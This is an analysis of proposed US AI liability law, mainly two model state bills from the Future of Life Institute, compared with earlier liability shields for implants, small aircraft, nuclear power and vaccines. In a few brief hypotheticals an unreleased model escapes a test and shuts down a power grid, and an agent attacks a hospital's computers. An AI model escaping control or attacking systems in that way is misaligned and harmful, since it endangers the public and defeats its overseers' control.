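In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful AI, published two model bills for US state legislatures. One would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault or defect. The other would treat frontier models as products, and it covers harm as small as an injury to one person. Neither contains a safe harbour. Both are demanding, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS of legislation up to June 2026, found that the states' most pro-regulatory AI proposals had made little progress while more modest ones became law.

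### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of these:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
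- more than $1 billion in property damage

Illinois's SB 3444 drew a similar line in order to take claims away.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. Whether a developer reaches the threshold therefore depends partly on how many customers it has. Suppose one company's chatbot has 200 million users and gives health advice that kills one in every million of them a year. A competitor's chatbot kills five in every million but has only 10 million users. The first company causes 200 deaths and is strictly liable for them, while the second causes 50 and is not, although its product is five times as dangerous.

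The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two domains of human thought, such as language and planning, and is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Victims will rarely have difficulty proving the second requirement, because the model will already have caused a catastrophe. The compute threshold applies to the developer rather than to the model that did the harm, so a company that has crossed it once is also liable for its smaller models. The bill does not cover a company that has never crossed the threshold, however dangerous its model.

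The bill excludes models "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. A model trained from scratch to run one factory's furnaces would qualify. The dosing tool in the clinic case probably would not, because the model inside it can do many other things. The exclusion is carelessly drafted, because it applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. A court would have to assume that the term means a frontier model.

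The bill exempts businesses that deploy, integrate, resell or host a frontier model, as well as end users, accredited universities, and suppliers of datasets and software tools. A firm loses the exemption if it is under common control with the frontier developer through day-to-day authority over the models. The exemption applies only to liability under the bill, so a careless deployer can still be sued for ordinary negligence.

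The bill applies to training as well as release, so unlike the EU directive, it covers models that never reached the market. If an unreleased model broke out of a test and shut down a power grid, its developer would have to pay for the damage.

The bill has a separate rule for released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall it. For five years after the release, the developer is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or any model derived from them. Suppose a developer releases weights in January 2028, and attackers use a modified copy to make a deadly pathogen. The developer is liable for deaths in 2031, but it will argue that its responsibility for deaths in 2034 has expired. The victims could answer that the bill's general rule has no time limit.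 That reading would make the five-year period almost pointless, so the developer probably has the better argument, though the victims could still sue for negligence.

### Frontier models as products

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would end the dispute over whether frontier AI models are products or services by classifying them as products, even when customers use them online. It would also treat a model's outputs as part of the product. If a model gave a doctor the wrong dose, for example, its developer could no longer argue that the output was only information.

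"Frontier" has a much wider meaning in this bill. The model must still work in at least two domains, but it only has to be capable of causing death, substantial injury or illness, severe psychological harm or serious infrastructure disruption if it ran without meaningful human control. Many ordinary chatbots would meet that test. A company is a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, whereas the strict liability bill requires both. A start-up with a modest general-purpose model could therefore be covered. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), describes the covered models as trained with 10^26 operations and states that start-ups are not liable, but courts would apply the bill itself.

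The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model. To use this exception, the developer must prove that the alteration materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks, that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change, and that the change caused the harm. Writing prompts, connecting the model to a database and routine fine-tuning (further training on extra data) do not count as substantial alterations. The small company in the clinic case did only this kind of work, so the frontier developer would remain the manufacturer. The exception also excludes any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". A developer that releases its weights knows that people will remove the safeguards, so it could hardly ever use the exception.

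The patient would still have to prove that the model was defective. The court would apply the state's existing tests for defects and consider three groups of factors.

The first group, human control, is the most unusual. The court asks whether a person could have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time. The bill's suggested controls are approval of each action for a model that works step by step with a user, live monitoring for one that works under supervision, and preset limits and a way to halt it for one that runs alone. An alert on a technician's phone would provide little control over an agent that could disable a hospital's computers in four seconds. The second group concerns security and safety procedures, such as protecting the weights from theft, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, and telling customers about known limitations. The third is testing before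 release, including whether red-teamers had enough independence and time.

In the clinic case, the developer could argue that a human was in control because the doctor saw the dose and could have rejected it. The patient's better argument is about testing, because the bill calls for tests specific to any high-risk field where the developer can foresee its model being used, and medicine is an obvious one.

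A frontier developer must keep records of all this for at least six years after release. If it cannot produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference and assume that the missing records would have counted against the developer. A company that never tests would therefore lose the advantage it has in Texas, because having no report could help the patient show a defect, though it would not help her show that the defect caused her injury.

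### Waivers, indemnities and compliance

Both bills void contract terms that would waive or limit a claim or fix in advance where the claimant must sue. The strict liability bill expressly voids arbitration clauses too, but that provision may be unenforceable because federal law protects arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule against arbitration clauses in injury claims against nursing homes. A chatbot's user might therefore still have to arbitrate. Most victims of a catastrophe, however, would have no contract with the developer and so no agreement to arbitrate.

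The bills also void indemnity clauses that protect a frontier developer, whether the parties signed them before or after the harm. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the EU directive goes that far. If the patient collected her $2 million from the frontier developer under the product bill, the developer could not use an indemnity clause in its licence to make the small company reimburse it. The developer could still seek a contribution for whatever share of the harm the small company had caused. The small company could still demand an indemnity from the clinic, because the bills void only indemnities that protect a frontier developer.

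The strict liability bill's version may be too broad. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend one, and liability insurance policies require insurers to do this. A court would probably not apply it to insurance, but an insurer facing a $1 billion claim would have a strong incentive to argue that it should. The product bill avoids the problem by mentioning only indemnities from firms in the model's own supply chain.

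The third clause, which appears only in the product bill, provides that compliance with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". This directly rejects the safe harbour, although a developer could still use its compliance record to argue that its model was not defective. The strict liability bill needs no such clause, because the developer's care is irrelevant to liability. Neither bill could stop Congress from passing a federal safe harbour that overrode state law.

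Under both bills, a developer also cannot defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously. California already has a similar rule, as Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Deployers under the two bills

The strict liability bill exempts deployers, but the product bill makes any deployer or distributor jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and that firm's own acts were a proximate cause of the harm. The deployer need not have been careless.

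Suppose a jury in the clinic case attributes 70% of the harm to the frontier developer, 20% to the small company and 10% to the clinic. The patient could collect the full $2 million from the clinic, whose insurer would then have to recover $1.8 million from the other two. The clinic might argue that it owes only $200,000, because the bill makes each firm liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. If the small company were bankrupt, the court's ruling on that argument could determine who bears the company's $400,000 share.

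Ramakrishnan describes a hobbyist who downloads a freely released model and puts it in a public app, and finds it hard to justify making the hobbyist pay for the developer's mistakes. The product bill would expose the hobbyist to that liability, because its definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses a frontier model or makes one available. The institute's summary of the bill states that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers", but also lists deployers among those who can be jointly liable.

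A state that passed both bills would largely cancel the strict liability bill's exemption for deployers. After a catastrophe, deployers would owe nothing under that bill but could be jointly liable under the product bill if the model was defective.

### The case for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier AI remains highly dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies control the evidence. It adds that those companies use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

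Courts might reach the same result without a new statute, but there are good reasons to doubt that they would. The business law professor Deven Desai argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI probably fits the test for abnormally dangerous activities, particularly when a company loses control of a model that it meant to keep isolated. He concedes, however, that the activity must not be in common use. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of liability to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger lies in how buyers use them. A legislature can instead declare the activity abnormally dangerous, as the bill does.

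The gun cases also show the main weakness of the tiger comparison, which is that it fits a model that attacks a network unprompted better than one that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, companies made a similar point about SB 1047, an earlier California bill. They said they were making a basic tool, much like electrical wire, and should not have to answer for what users did with it. Unlike the strict liability bill, the product bill is partly consistent with this argument, because a maker of wire is liable when the wire is defective.

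Another objection is that separate state liability rules would slow innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes this view to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas. The concern about small developers is a weak objection to the strict liability bill, which excludes them, but a fair criticism of the product bill, which defines "frontier developer" much more loosely.

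### Losses too large to pay

According to the strict liability bill's findings, losses from a catastrophe could exceed what any victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure against. They could also exceed what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer cannot foresee them all, which also makes them hard to insure against. He points out that this is partly why courts have declined to hold makers of sound components liable for other firms' defective products.

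Insolvency also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programmes, when a possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected cost is the price of the programme plus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion. Society's expected cost is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion.

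| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer and the worst for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law would do better, because a developer that took enough care would owe nothing, but his figures support this only if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then choose that programme, because its total cost would fall to $50 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would do better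 to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Neither strict liability nor negligence gives a company enough reason to prevent losses forty times its size.

Under shared residual liability, a remedy proposed in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare, the other frontier companies would have to cover any costs of a catastrophe that the responsible company could not pay. The proposal is based on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Careful companies would object to paying for a reckless competitor, but they would also have a strong reason to watch it. The institute's bills share liability only among companies that contributed to the same model, and they do not require anyone to carry insurance.

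The objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. A frontier developer worth tens of billions of dollars can pay for the damage from a $2 billion blackout, and strict liability gives it good reason to prevent one.

### Whether strict liability rewards care

Under the strict liability bill, precautions do not reduce even a solvent developer's liability for a catastrophe, so they benefit the developer only if they prevent one. Ramakrishnan thinks this would weaken AI companies' lawyers and compliance staff, who could no longer tell their managers that following best practice would protect the company in court. He also expects developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit.

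Supporters usually defend strict liability as a way to prevent harm. They expect a developer that must pay for every catastrophe to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to consider whether to release the model at all. Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that scientists do not yet know how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan disagrees, since a court can find the release itself negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right about the law, but victims would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable, which the strict liability bill would not require.

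Weil has also suggested subsidies for beneficial AI, so that developers are not discouraged from building it. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a company from blocking one risky but useful feature. The strict liability bill limits this problem by covering only catastrophes, but because it counts harm over twelve months, it could also cover a very popular chatbot's ordinary advice.

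### Released weights and careless deployers

Developers that release weights would take on five years of liability for other people's changes, and some would stop releasing weights. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works, and open release can keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. Ramakrishnan adds that if dangerous hacking abilities become common anyway, releasing a capable model might help defenders more than attackers. Strict liability would apply regardless of these benefits.

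Strict liability could also increase risk by encouraging developers to release their models for download. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can log what users do, and victims can demand those logs. If attackers run a downloaded copy on their own computers, victims may never be able to prove which model the attackers used. Victims must still prove causation under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan argues that a developer may face less legal risk if it releases its model for download, even though this is more dangerous. Under negligence law, choosing the more dangerous option without a good reason would at least count against the developer.

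The bill's supporters can point out that the rule applies only to foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years. They can also argue that a developer cannot fix or withdraw a released model, so it should be most confident that the model is safe before publishing the weights. That argument seems right for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. It is harder to apply to general coding ability, which almost everyone finds useful and criminals occasionally misuse.

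The exemption for deployers creates a different risk, because a company using a model has less reason to be careful if the developer pays for everything. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university receives a model's weights, fine-tunes them badly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient suffers. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university, but the strict liability bill would make it pay if enough patients died.

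The best answer to this objection is that the university would still be liable for negligence under ordinary law. But victims who can collect all their damages from a rich developer without proving fault may not bother to sue anyone else. The bill gives the developer a right to contribution only from other frontier developers, though the developer might try to recover from the university under the state's general law. The developer can also refuse to supply customers it does not trust, or cut off those that misuse its model, but not if it has released the weights.

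The product bill makes deployers share the liability, which keeps them careful but exposes small firms to claims over defects they could not have found. LawAI, a research organisation, earlier recommended a similar approach to Congress, combining joint and several liability for harm involving AI with "some limitations" on powerful developers' use of indemnities. Those limits could still allow an indemnity that covers only the customer's own carelessness, which the institute's bills would void.

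## What earlier liability shields did in other industries

Congress has restricted damages claims against several industries before, and the results are some of the best evidence about what a shield for AI developers might do. The laws on nuclear power and vaccines gave injured people another source of money, but Section 230 and the law on small aircraft did not. The law on implant materials protected suppliers but left the implant's manufacturer liable.

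| Industry | Whom the law protects | Who can still pay the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Implant materials (1998) | Suppliers of raw materials and parts | The implant's manufacturer, and sometimes a negligent supplier if the manufacturer cannot pay in full |
| Small aircraft (1994) | Manufacturers of aircraft and parts more than 18 years old | Usually nobody, unless someone such as the pilot was careless |
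| Nuclear power (1957) | Plant owners, above a cap, and their suppliers | The plant's insurer, then the owners of every large reactor |
| Vaccines (1986) | Vaccine manufacturers | A federal fund financed by a tax on each dose |

None of the RISE Act, Illinois's SB 3444 and the March 2025 version of California's SB 813 created a compensation fund or required insurance. In that respect they are closer to the aircraft law than to the nuclear law.

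### Implant materials

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart and damage patients' bones, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 suits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from selling the material, won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

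DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant manufacturers. Many of the others demanded strong indemnity clauses and proof that the buyer could honour them. Companies that made pacemakers and heart valves lost suppliers because of failures in other companies' products.

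Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. A supplier of raw materials or parts for an implant can be liable for harm from it only if the supplier also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not match the contract or the agreed specifications and this caused the harm. The supplier does not have to test, disclose or certify anything to qualify for this protection. It can ask the judge to dismiss the claim at the start, and until the judge rules, the victim can demand very few of the supplier's documents.

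Under the act, the victim has 90 days after a final judgment in her suit against the manufacturer to ask the judge to bring the supplier back into the case. She must show that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused her injury, and that she is unlikely to collect all her damages from the other defendants. This may be difficult because the trial record she must rely on was built without most of the supplier's documents. The act also excludes claims over the silicone in breast implants, so it did not resolve one of the two disputes that had frightened suppliers.

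Galasso and Luo measured how implant innovation changed after suppliers withdrew. They sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories and compared categories made up almost entirely of implants with all the others. They left out jaw and breast implants, where demand might have fallen for other reasons. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, the average implant category produced about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 it would have produced if it had kept pace with other devices.

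Patients avoiding implants, or manufacturers fearing suits against themselves, could explain some of that fall. But American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms. Foreign firms faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States, but could buy materials abroad more easily. Applications to sell the highest-risk implants also fell, by about half in the economists' preferred estimate. Patents on the polymers did not fall, because suppliers had much larger markets elsewhere.

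The 36% figure measures the effect of suppliers' fear of lawsuits, not the benefit of the 1998 act. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the act, but manufacturers had also looked for new suppliers and offered stronger indemnities. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive". By 2016 suppliers had invoked the act in just five cases, and they won all five.

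Galasso and Luo also could not establish whether society was worse off. They estimate that the missing devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused.

Other research suggests that implants were an unusual case. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in which companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 work found less patenting of medical devices in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Liability can encourage innovation because companies try to invent safer products. Their 2026 paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced new product launches by the companies sued and by others selling the same type of device. The effect did not spread to other types of device,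 and patenting did not slow.

A frontier developer resembles DuPont in some ways. It sells one general-purpose input to many small companies, cannot know everything they will do with it, and is much richer than most of them. If the dosing company in the clinic case went bankrupt, the patient would sue the developer for the same reason Vitek's patients sued DuPont. The developer might then stop selling to medical software companies, including careful ones. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

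The comparison also fails because polymer suppliers could abandon the implant market and lose almost no revenue. Sales for implants were worth 0.005% of sales to other industries. A frontier developer's main business is selling access to its model, so it could not give up downstream use in general, though it might give up a few risky fields, such as medicine or products for children.

A model also contributes much more to the finished product than a polymer does. DuPont supplied plastic for a jaw joint it did not design, whereas the developer's model calculates the dose itself. A court can test whether a batch of plastic met its specifications, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a model that answers almost any question. If an AI statute treated the results in a model card as specifications, developers would have a reason to publish vague ones.

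Suppose Congress copied the 1998 act for AI, and the patient won her $2 million from the dosing company, which could pay only $500,000. She could ask the judge to bring the frontier developer back into the case and try to collect the other $1.5 million by proving that the developer was negligent. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had met the disclosure conditions would owe her nothing for ordinary negligence. DuPont's experience supports the 1998 act's approach better than the RISE Act's, because DuPont's main expense was defending claims that it won. Dismissing suppliers from weak cases early reduces that expense and still leaves careless suppliers liable for their own mistakes.

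### Small aircraft

By the early 1990s, American manufacturers of small aircraft faced suits over planes they had sold decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars suits against the manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered. It covers aircraft built for fewer than 20 passengers, except when they are flying scheduled passenger services. A separate 18-year period starts for each replacement part.

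Four kinds of claim survive. People who were not aboard can still sue, and so can passengers travelling for emergency medical treatment. A written warranty remains enforceable. A victim can also sue if she proves that the manufacturer knowingly gave the federal aviation regulator misleading information, or withheld required information, about something connected to her injury.

The law took effect at once for about 65% of small aircraft. Most victims probably could not recover their losses elsewhere, because distributors and leasing companies could usually rely on the manufacturer's defences (Helland and Tabarrok, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, 2008). A passenger could still sue a careless pilot. But if an old part failed and nobody had been careless in flying or maintaining the plane, the passenger or her family bore the loss. The same was true for a pilot injured in his own plane.

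Helland and Tabarrok used the law to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they cannot sue the manufacturer. This is usually hard to measure because a change in liability also affects the manufacturer's behaviour. Here the manufacturer had finished designing and building the plane at least 18 years earlier, so any sudden change at that age had to come mostly from the people using it.

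In a sample of 20,000 aircraft, they compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after 1994. After allowing for age, model and other differences, they found that losing the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%. The reduction was almost the same when they included only planes that turned 18 after the law passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no reduction. In the final version of the study, the reduction was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

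The owners and pilots seem to have avoided some riskier flying. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying fell by 67%, though from a low starting point. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often, but this finding is less certain because the data come from planes that had accidents.

The aircraft study supports one argument for the RISE Act, because it is evidence that people change what they do when they bear more of the cost of accidents. A doctor whose insurer cannot share the damages with a developer may check the tool's dose more carefully, or stop using the tool when she does not trust it.

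But a doctor often cannot tell which of a tool's answers is wrong, whereas a pilot knows that flying at night is dangerous and can wait until morning. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the supposed AI product gave them a wrong suggestion. Making doctors pay more would give them a stronger reason to catch such errors, but it would not make the errors easier to see.

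The two cases also differ in who is at risk, since a pilot can die in the crash, whereas a doctor's mistake injures someone else. The RISE Act would take away the claim of the patient in the clinic case, even though she is more like a person on the ground or a passenger in an air ambulance, whose claims Congress preserved.

The study also cannot show how a shield would affect AI developers, because the aircraft manufacturers could no longer redesign the planes their shield covered. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix it at any time, and a shield might reduce its incentive to do so. The closest AI equivalent to an old plane is a model whose weights the developer released years ago. The Future of Life Institute's bill would similarly end strict liability for released weights after five years, although victims could still sue for negligence.

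Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. As a result, the average plane became older, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which have more accidents.

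The argument that liability keeps people using older, worse products is a weaker case for an AI shield, because developers replace their models within months and can move customers of a hosted model to the new version. The home-built planes are a better comparison. If liability drives medical software companies out of business or makes their tools too expensive, some doctors and patients will instead ask a general chatbot that doesn't check whether doses are within a safe range.

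### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owner of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident, but it also requires the industry to have a large sum available. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the limit was crucial in establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and the industry still regards it as necessary for building new reactors. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme until the end of 2065.

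The operator of each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the excess for each reactor, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds as much as $15.0 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, the most the industry has to pay.

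The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) limits the charge to $24.7 million a year per reactor per accident, so collecting the full pool would take more than six years. Owners must prove every year that they could pay. If an owner fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security and eventually end its licence.

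In return for the cap, the owner must take on all liability to the public, so victims do not have to work out whether the owner, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier was at fault. After a severe release that the regulator classifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner must also give up most of its defences, including the argument that it was not careless.

The worst accidents could still cost far more than the cap. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident, with three reactors releasing radiation, would be $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion unpaid. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

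No accident has yet required money from the industry pool. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money ready for families by the time the governor recommended that some of them leave, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of insurance then available. The regulator decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owner kept its legal defences. The litigation did not end until 2003.

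Three Mile Island is good evidence that compulsory insurance can get emergency money to people quickly. It provides little evidence about whether owners would keep paying into the pool for years after a disaster at a competitor's plant. It also doesn't settle the main objection to the act, that the cap subsidises nuclear power by sparing owners part of the cost of the worst accidents. Owners have less financial reason to prevent damage they will never have to pay for. The pool may reduce this problem a little, because every owner has a reason to watch the others. But the charge is the same for all large reactors, so an owner with an excellent safety record gets no discount.

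A shield of this kind would treat victims of an AI catastrophe much better than SB 3444 would have. In the earlier example, an agent attacked a hospital's systems and 150 patients lost a total of $600 million, but under SB 3444 they could recover only the small software company's $20 million. Under rules like those for nuclear plants, the frontier developer's insurer would pay $500 million, and all the frontier developers, including the one whose model was involved, would split the remaining $100 million equally. If the harm were severe enough, the patients would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

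An AI pool would be harder to build, however. Ninety-five reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but there are only a few frontier developers. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. They might also need the money at the same time, because they train their models in similar ways and one attack could work against several models.

Insurers would also find it harder to estimate the losses. A reactor stays in one place, and the federal formula for insuring a small reactor uses its power and the number of people living nearby. But a flaw in a widely used model could injure people in every state on the same day. The pool also depends on licences, since an owner that refuses to pay can lose the right to run its plant. The United States does not license frontier models, so Congress would need another way to make developers pay.

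The nuclear system's insurance requirement would be easier to copy than the rest of it. Charlie Bullock's proposal that AI companies carry insurance against catastrophes would require neither a liability cap nor a pool. Victims could still sue a developer for losses above its insurance.

### Vaccines

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most claims over routine vaccines from ordinary lawsuits to a federal compensation programme. An injured person files a petition, and a court official called a special master decides it without a jury. The petitioner must show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that it was defective or that its manufacturer was careless. For some injuries that begin within a set time after vaccination, the special master presumes the vaccine was the cause.

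The fund's money comes from a tax of $0.75 on each dose for every disease it prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme, states that the programme can pay medical expenses, lost wages, reasonable lawyers' fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. There is no limit on the total award. The website PolicyRisk puts the fund's payments so far at more than $5 billion and its current balance at about $4.6 billion.

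A victim must use the programme before she can sue the manufacturer. She can reject the result and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. She can still claim, for example, that the manufacturer contaminated a batch.

The evidence on innovation is encouraging but hard to interpret. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which linked three federal policies to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the compensation fund. The other two, a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and Medicare's decision to pay for flu vaccines, directly increased sales. The combined figure therefore does not show how much of the increase came from the liability shield.

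Suppose a similar fund covered AI tools that recommend drug doses. Of the patient's $2 million loss, $1.4 million is medical care and lost wages, and $600,000 is pain and suffering. The fund would pay her $1.65 million. That is $350,000 less than if she won in court, but she would not have to prove that the developer, the dosing company or the doctor was at fault. She would be better off than in the sepsis case under the RISE Act, where the doctor was not careless and the patient recovered nothing.

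A ten-cent tax on each of 100 million recommendations would raise $10 million, enough to compensate about six such patients, before the cost of running the fund. If the tools injured 60 people, the tax would have to rise to at least a dollar.

A fund for every kind of harm from a general-purpose model would be much harder to run than one for vaccine injuries. Millions of people receive the same few vaccines, so researchers can compare them with unvaccinated people and learn which injuries a vaccine causes. A chatbot gives each user different answers, and the harm might be an overdose, a suicide or a missed court deadline. The fund would have to investigate causation separately in almost every case, which would remove much of its advantage over a lawsuit.

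An AI fund modelled on the vaccine programme would also be slow to cover new products. Before the programme can cover a new vaccine, Congress must approve a tax on it and the health secretary must issue a regulation. A developer could replace its model several times in the meantime, so the fund would have to cover a type of use, such as dosing, instead of naming particular models.

The vaccine tax is the same however many injuries a vaccine causes, so it gives manufacturers no financial reason to make their vaccines safer. This matters less for vaccines than it would for AI, because regulators test vaccines before sale but do not test many AI tools. An AI fund could charge each developer according to the injuries its own tools had caused, as many workplace accident insurers do with employers. A new developer would have no record to base the charge on, but an established one would pay more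 if it ignored a fault.

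## Which firms bear the cost under each design

What a developer pays after an accident depends on which statute applies, who was using the model, how much harm it did and what the firms agreed in advance. The table compares the main American and European designs.

| Design | Whom it covers | Condition | Effect | What it leaves out | Can a contract change who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developers, including firms that build on another firm's model | Publish a model card, a specification and guidance for professionals | Immunity | Recklessness, fraud, use without a professional | Yes, though an indemnity from an immune developer may fail |
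| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers | Publish two safety documents and follow the protocol until release | No liability for mass harm | Recklessness, intent, smaller harms | Yes |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Any defendant | A certificate on the day of the injury | Affirmative defence | Intentional misconduct | Yes |
| California SB 813, enacted | Either side in a suit | An audit that followed a recognised standard | Evidence only | Any bar to a claim | Yes |
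| Texas act | Firms the state sues | Discover the violation, or cure it within 60 days | No state penalty | Damages claims | Yes |
| Colorado's replacement act | Firms the state sues | Cure the violation within 60 days | No state penalty | Damages claims, knowing or repeated violations | Yes, except for some discrimination claims |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | None | Product liability, partly strict | Suits by companies | Not by waiver or unreasonable cap, but probably by indemnity |
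| EU directive | Manufacturers, including component makers | None | Strict liability for defects | Companies' losses, purely financial loss | Only between the firms |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | None | Strict liability without a defect | Harm below its thresholds | No, except perhaps by arbitration clause |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | None | Product liability | Single-task models | Not in a frontier developer's favour |

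The shields contain few rules about contracts because a developer that owes the victim nothing has no liability to pass on. The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive protect the victim's claim, but a frontier developer can probably still require a smaller customer, by contract, to reimburse what it pays the victim. For injuries like the patient's, only the institute's product bill prevents that.

### The patient hurt by the dosing tool

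In the clinic case, suppose a jury blames the doctor for 60% of the patient's $2 million loss, the dosing company for 30% and the frontier developer for 10%. The state has joint and several liability, and all three can pay. Under ordinary tort law, the patient collects the full $2 million. After the defendants divide that sum by share of fault, the doctor's insurer has paid $1.2 million, the dosing company $600,000 and the developer $200,000. If the licence requires the dosing company to indemnify the developer, the developer gets its $200,000 back and the dosing company pays $800,000.

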